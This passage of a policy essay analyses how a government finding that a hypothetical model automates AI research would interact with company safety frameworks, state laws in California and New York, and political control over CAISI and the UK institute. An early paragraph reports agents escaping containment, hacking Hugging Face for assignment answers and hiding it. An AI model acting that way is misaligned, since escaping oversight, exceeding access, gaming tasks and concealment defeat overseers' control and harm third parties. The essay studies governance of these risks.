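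In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The argument is weak in the middle. The institutes would have measured how well M does an engineer's job, but not how much faster the developer's models would improve as a result, or what the next one could do. An official would therefore be asking a judge to accept a forecast about a model that nobody has built. Faster engineering might not lead to equally fast improvement, because experiments need computing power and a laboratory with all the engineers it wants may still have to wait for chips. There is also no accepted way to make the missing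 measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that neither recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) nor loss of control has agreed evaluation methods.

A recent incident gives the argument some support. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Capable agents can evidently get out of control while doing technical work, but these agents did the damage by hacking, which officials can already test for.

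An official worried about M would therefore do better to ask for a second test. The institutes could give M unsupervised access to a copy of the developer's training code and see whether it tried to disable monitoring or break into other computers. Existing powers would cover a bad result much better than they covered the first finding. M might also do well on the National Security Agency's hacking benchmarks, since AI research and hacking both require a lot of skill with code. The declaration about research would have been useful mainly as a reason to run these tests.

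### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Some developers have already accepted that automated AI research could be dangerous enough to need its own threshold. They put these thresholds in safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do as its models become more capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the lower one if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would as their assistant. OpenAI would then need strong security controls, chiefly to stop anyone from stealing the model. The higher threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the higher threshold until it had specified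 adequate safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to improve security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set a higher threshold, for a model that could automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

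M would probably have met OpenAI's lower threshold. It might have met Anthropic's, although a researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running and an engineer often does not. The declaration alone would not have shown that M met Google DeepMind's, because one engineer's work is only part of a team's. A government finding in ordinary language may therefore not match the wording of the promise it is meant to trigger. Even if the two matched closely, the developer might only have to guard M better, and could still use it to build the next model.

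The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Both companies said they would draw on outside expertise, but neither promised to treat a government's finding as conclusive.

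A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing in part that a pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

### What California and New York enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given some of these promises legal force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The Act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

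The developer must describe in the framework how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", how it tests for them and what precautions it takes. It must also describe how it reviews these thresholds, tests and precautions before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The provision on internal use matters for M because the developer has not released M.

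However, developers choose their own thresholds, and SB 53 does not require one for automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much the same as the FRONTIER Act's, so a developer could comply without mentioning AI research. A developer that did include such a threshold would have to follow it. It might argue that the threshold was unrelated to catastrophic risk and so was not part of the framework the law requires, but this would be hard to argue if it had adopted the threshold because it feared losing control of its models.

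Whether a promise can be enforced also depends on which document contains it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, covering risks such as cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. California probably could not penalise a company under SB 53 for breaking a promise that appeared only in a voluntary policy, unless the company had also made misleading statements about it.

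New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It largely copies California's law, including the duty to follow a framework whose thresholds the developer chooses, but it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail".

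New York's legislators also created a rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, so it could perhaps make developers disclose what government testers have told them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could. He cites xAI as an example of how little California's law requires. The company complied by publishing a framework that described its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

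Neither state law gives CAISI or the UK institute a role in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers must describe how they use "third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and a government tester could be one of them, but this requirement does not oblige developers to accept an assessor's conclusions.

CAISI's guidance is more likely than its findings to become binding in California. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document on reporting serious safety incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document then breaks state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. New York has a similar provision. If CAISI wrote suitable guidance, a state could therefore penalise a developer that chose to follow it but failed to meet its standards. A finding about M would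 still not be binding, because the provisions cover incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, and a finding that M is good at engineering is not an incident.

### When the developer disagrees with the finding

Suppose the developer's framework does have a threshold for automated AI research. CAISI declares that M has crossed it, but the developer's own testers think M still needs too much help.

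Whether the developer has broken its promise depends heavily on the wording. If it promised to add safeguards once it determined that a model had crossed the threshold, it could say that it had not determined this. A court might not accept this if the developer had refused to look at the evidence or had acted in bad faith, but an honest mistake would probably not break the promise. If the developer had instead promised safeguards for any model that had the ability, a judge could decide whether M had it, and CAISI's finding would be important evidence against the developer.

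The developer might also have promised to follow a procedure, such as repeating its tests every few months or asking an outside group to review them. Proving that the developer skipped a test would be much easier than proving a claim about M's abilities, so an attorney general might first check whether the developer followed the procedure.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. Suppose M's developer releases M and publishes a summary of its tests, as both laws require. It writes that M is far below its threshold for automated research and does not mention that CAISI told it the opposite. The attorney general could argue that this was misleading. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the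 circumstances, but this would be harder to show because it had already received CAISI's report. The developer could considerably reduce its legal risk by publishing both conclusions and explaining why it disagreed with CAISI.

If the developer kept M for internal use, it would not have to publish this summary. It would still have to give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California and New York both exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so state officials might learn before the public that the developer disagreed with CAISI.

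Only the state's attorney general can sue for these violations. California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so the total might grow. Neither law expressly lets the attorney general stop a company from using a model. A developer that thought M would help it get ahead of its rivals might well risk the penalty.

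A finding that CAISI kept private might still reach the attorney general through an employee of the developer who had seen CAISI's report. California's SB 53 could protect that employee, because it bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess serious safety risks and who report, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing contract with CAISI required the developer to keep results secret, the developer could argue that it did not have to publish them.

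Neither law limits the attorney general to American evidence, so a report by the UK institute could serve the same purpose. The report might have more legal effect in California than in Britain, where no Act requires developers to publish or follow safety frameworks.

Illinois has passed a third law, which adds independent audits. An auditor checking whether M's developer had followed its framework would have good reason to ask about a contrary finding from CAISI. But developers would choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock points out that Illinois gave its officials no explicit power to write rules for the auditors.

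### Whether federal law overrides the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but no federal statute had preempted the state AI laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Trump administration has tried other methods. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules impliedly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

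The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. It is probably right about the executive order, since a president cannot repeal a state law by instructing federal staff. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. California's attorney general can therefore enforce SB 53 for now, although a developer facing a penalty would almost certainly challenge the law on one of those grounds.

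Congress could change this by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt existing state laws, or it might cover any duty beyond those in the Act. In November Representative Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal Act would survive. Someone would then have to decide whether requiring developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves is more protective than the federal rules, and the answer might differ between parts of the same state law.

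The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress overrides state laws before federal rules are ready, neither will work for a while. If CAISI made its finding during that gap, M's developer might not be subject to any enforceable framework.

### Proposals that name the capability

In September 2026 Trump ordered his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" for Congress, according to M. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, which ended on 28 November. Congress has not enacted a definition.

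The order's definition of "super intelligence" includes everything that an existing statute defines as AI, even an email spam filter. If Congress adopted a definition this broad, M would be covered before anyone tested it, and a finding about its research ability would make no difference. A definition based on ability would matter more, because someone would have to decide which models met it. Trump gave the drafting to Kratsios, in consultation with other agency heads as appropriate, and Wiley describes no special role for CAISI. But the firm expects related changes to the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, so Congress might alter the wording under which CAISI operates.

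The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have much greater consequences. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers AI that could easily be modified to do so, and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

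Research engineering is one domain, so the declaration about M would not by itself meet the first part of this definition. But a model that could do the job unaided would probably be good at many other things, and the developer might find it hard to show that M was not easy to modify. A November 2026 article in *Reason* magazine, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, argued that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, M might be illegal whatever the institutes found about its research.

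*Reason* also reported that the bill would outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, which Sanders and Casar left out of their summary. A trait that covered automated AI research would come closest to making the declaration about M legally important, because the declaration would then be evidence that the developer was breaking the law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would need to define the term precisely, because a model that does an engineer's work may still depend on people to decide what to build and to pay for the computing power.

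The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. M's developer would probably have to stop work on its next model even without a finding about M. The new agency, advised by a board of experts, would monitor dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention CAISI. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The developer would need a chance to challenge the evidence before facing penalties this severe.

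A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to monitor how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*. Under the Act, making a finding about M would be part of CAISI's statutory duties, but monitoring would not oblige M's developer to stop using M unless Congress separately required it.

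## Who decides whether a finding is made and published

Before a finding about M could influence a minister or a judge, one of the institutes would have to run the test, record the result and show it to somebody outside. The institute's superiors could intervene at any of these steps. CAISI's staff answer to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. Lutnick needed only an announcement to turn the old AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which he did "under the direction of President Trump", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

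### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out within days, and accounts of why differ. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military uses of its models.

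The Commerce Department gave a milder account. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to change direction. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and they disagree about whether the department or the White House made the decision. A government might reasonably hesitate to let someone judge his former employer's models, but the administration could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

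His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. This departure is better documented because a named Commerce spokesperson, Benno Kass, confirmed the resignation to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). Executive Gov reported that a department official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November.

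### The missing web page and the June halt

By 11 May, six days after NIST announced CAISI's latest testing agreements, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters checked the site itself and reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no explanation. Deleting an announcement does not cancel an agreement, but the public had little other information about these agreements.

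The halt to CAISI's published assessments is harder to document, because the administration does not seem to have published a written order. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the same report and names Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

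The reported reason was national security, which is plausible. A detailed public comparison of models' hacking abilities helps defenders, but criminals can also use it to choose a model. A week earlier, in Executive Order 14409, Trump had let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified assessments of those abilities with developers and researchers.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the security concerns but objected to the halt. In a letter sent on 26 June, he asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

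CAISI still published some of its work. It released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, and six days later the two institutes released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. So when the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, that could have been true only of the autumn. Even then CAISI could still publish on methods, and on 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring how much AI systems help the people who use them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

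Both of the July assessments were mainly about Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that the instruction covered only new assessments of American models, or that officials made an exception for China. Either would make CAISI less likely to publish a report on M, which is American and unreleased.

Superiors can also shape a finding by choosing what the testers look for. If nobody tests M's ability to do research, there is no finding about it to suppress. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest publications. CAISI's key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with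 those reports, since they cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. CAISI's staff, rather than their superiors, may have decided to leave it out.

### Questions from Congress

By August several members of Congress wanted explanations. Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for the changes of director, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. He wrote that Fall had resigned, but later in the same letter he cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The five senators who wrote on 3 August asked how officials record the changes they informally ask a developer to make to a model, and how this complies with public records laws (U.S. Senate, 2026).

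Members of Congress can ask such questions without getting answers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, told Lutnick in October that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years". She gave him until 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her requests covered more than CAISI. As a member of the minority, she could not issue a subpoena, a power held by the committee's majority. On 12 November she told the agencies the committee oversees to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026).

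A week later the White House fired Cairncross, according to sources cited in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nothing suggests that the halt ended when he was fired, but his successor could probably lift it as informally as Cairncross reportedly imposed it.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's staff now answer informally to a White House office. Its sources for this were two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. ABC News reported that critics feared officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence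 and perhaps more money.

The second argument has some weight because CAISI seems to have had little say in the June export order. With a direct channel to the White House, CAISI might get a finding about M to the president in an afternoon. But a presidential adviser could use the same channel to stop the finding before the Secretary of Commerce or Congress knew it existed, and an informal arrangement leaves little record of who stopped it.

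An institute can have close ties to those in power and still publish its findings. Jade Leung was the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, according to Transformer. Yet the institute has published far more about American models in 2026 than CAISI has.

### Control over the UK institute

A minister can set the UK AI Security Institute's priorities and, in general, decide whether it publishes its findings. British ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. Officials who appear before a parliamentary committee speak on their minister's behalf, so the institute's directors have no separate right to tell MPs what it found.

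The Civil Service Code limits what a minister can ask for. A 2010 Act requires the government to have this code, and officials must follow it. They must base their advice on the evidence and may not ignore inconvenient facts. If a minister told the institute's staff to write that M had failed a test it had passed, they would have to refuse, and they could complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. But the code also forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, so the minister could accept an accurate report on M and tell the staff to keep it private.

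The government does not seem to have published a rule on who approves the release of an evaluation. The institute's officials probably clear most releases under the minister's authority. Burnham himself asked for the publication of the directors' letter in November. The government's principles on scientific advice, which are not law, favour publication unless there are overriding reasons against it, such as national security.

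The AI Security Institute's record on publication is fairly good. It disguised the names of the five models in its first published results, in May 2024. By 2026 it was naming the models it tested, including in its embarrassing account of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did in the July tests. That same month it said it intended to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, and announcing a test in advance makes it harder to withhold the result.

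However, this record contains only what ministers allowed the institute to publish, and outsiders cannot tell which results it withheld or why. The institute's best-known results this year are about hacking. But to explain how M automates research, the institute might have to reveal how a company builds its next product, and the company would have good reason to object.

### Freedom of information

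Anyone can ask NIST for a finding under the US Freedom of Information Act, but several exemptions could apply. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers, among other things, internal deliberations. M's developer would probably invoke Exemption 4 for anything CAISI learned from the developer's private records.

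Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text of the unpublished testing framework in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

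On 30 October officials refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), these included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which officials withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and said it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

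The refusal is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August, when they reportedly described the thresholds, but not the framework, as classified. Exemption 5 is also a questionable basis for withholding a finished policy, because courts generally do not let agencies treat rules they have adopted as deliberation. A judge may still order the release of some of the text, but the case is already three months old, which is long enough for M's developer to build a good deal.

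The informal reporting line could make a request even harder, because the Act does not cover parts of the White House that only advise the president. The Act would still cover NIST's own copy of a finding, but if CAISI's staff warned a presidential adviser in person, NIST might have no record to release.

British law has similar gaps. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials can withhold information when the need to protect national security or commercial interests outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Information that came from GCHQ is exempt regardless of the public interest. The institute works closely with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, so some of the institute's most serious findings may be exempt on that ground.

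### Scientific integrity policies and fixed terms

US agencies have scientific integrity policies that forbid officials from suppressing or distorting research for political reasons. One of the best-known tests came inside the Commerce Department in September 2019, when Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama and government forecasters in Birmingham said that it did not. Their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. An outside panel later found that the agency's acting head had broken its integrity policy, but he kept his job.

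An administration can also easily change these policies. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the changes made under Biden and put a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so CAISI's staff might have to complain about political interference to a political appointee.

A fixed term would give CAISI's director little protection from being fired unless Congress also limited the grounds for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has made such limits harder to defend. *Seila Law* (2020) left Congress some room to protect lower-ranking officials who have narrow duties and no power to make policy. A director who only tests models might qualify. If Congress made the director's findings binding on companies, the job would look much more like policymaking, and courts would be more likely to strike down the protection.

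### What a statute would have to add

Establishing CAISI or the UK institute by statute would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a minister from dismissing its head or withholding its reports. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct from inside the department, has protection that CAISI lacks. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the Secretary supervises the inspector general but may not stop an investigation. The inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the Secretary can add comments to those reports but cannot rewrite them.

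These rules mattered after the hurricane statement. The inspector general investigated and complained that the department's lawyers were trying to keep much of her report secret. She published the report, which criticized senior Commerce officials, in July 2020. CAISI's staff would have had no comparable right to publish over the department's objections.

Congress could give CAISI similar protection without letting it publish dangerous details. At a few departments, including Defense, the Secretary may stop an inspector general's investigation for reasons such as national security but must then tell Congress why. A law could likewise let the Secretary of Commerce withhold a finding about M from the public, as long as the relevant committees received the full text and the reasons for withholding it. Parliament could require the same of British ministers, perhaps through the committee that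 already oversees the intelligence agencies in secret.

Even the inspectors general are not secure in their jobs. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. A CAISI director dismissed over M might win a similar ruling, but if it also took eight months, it would come too late to get the finding published.
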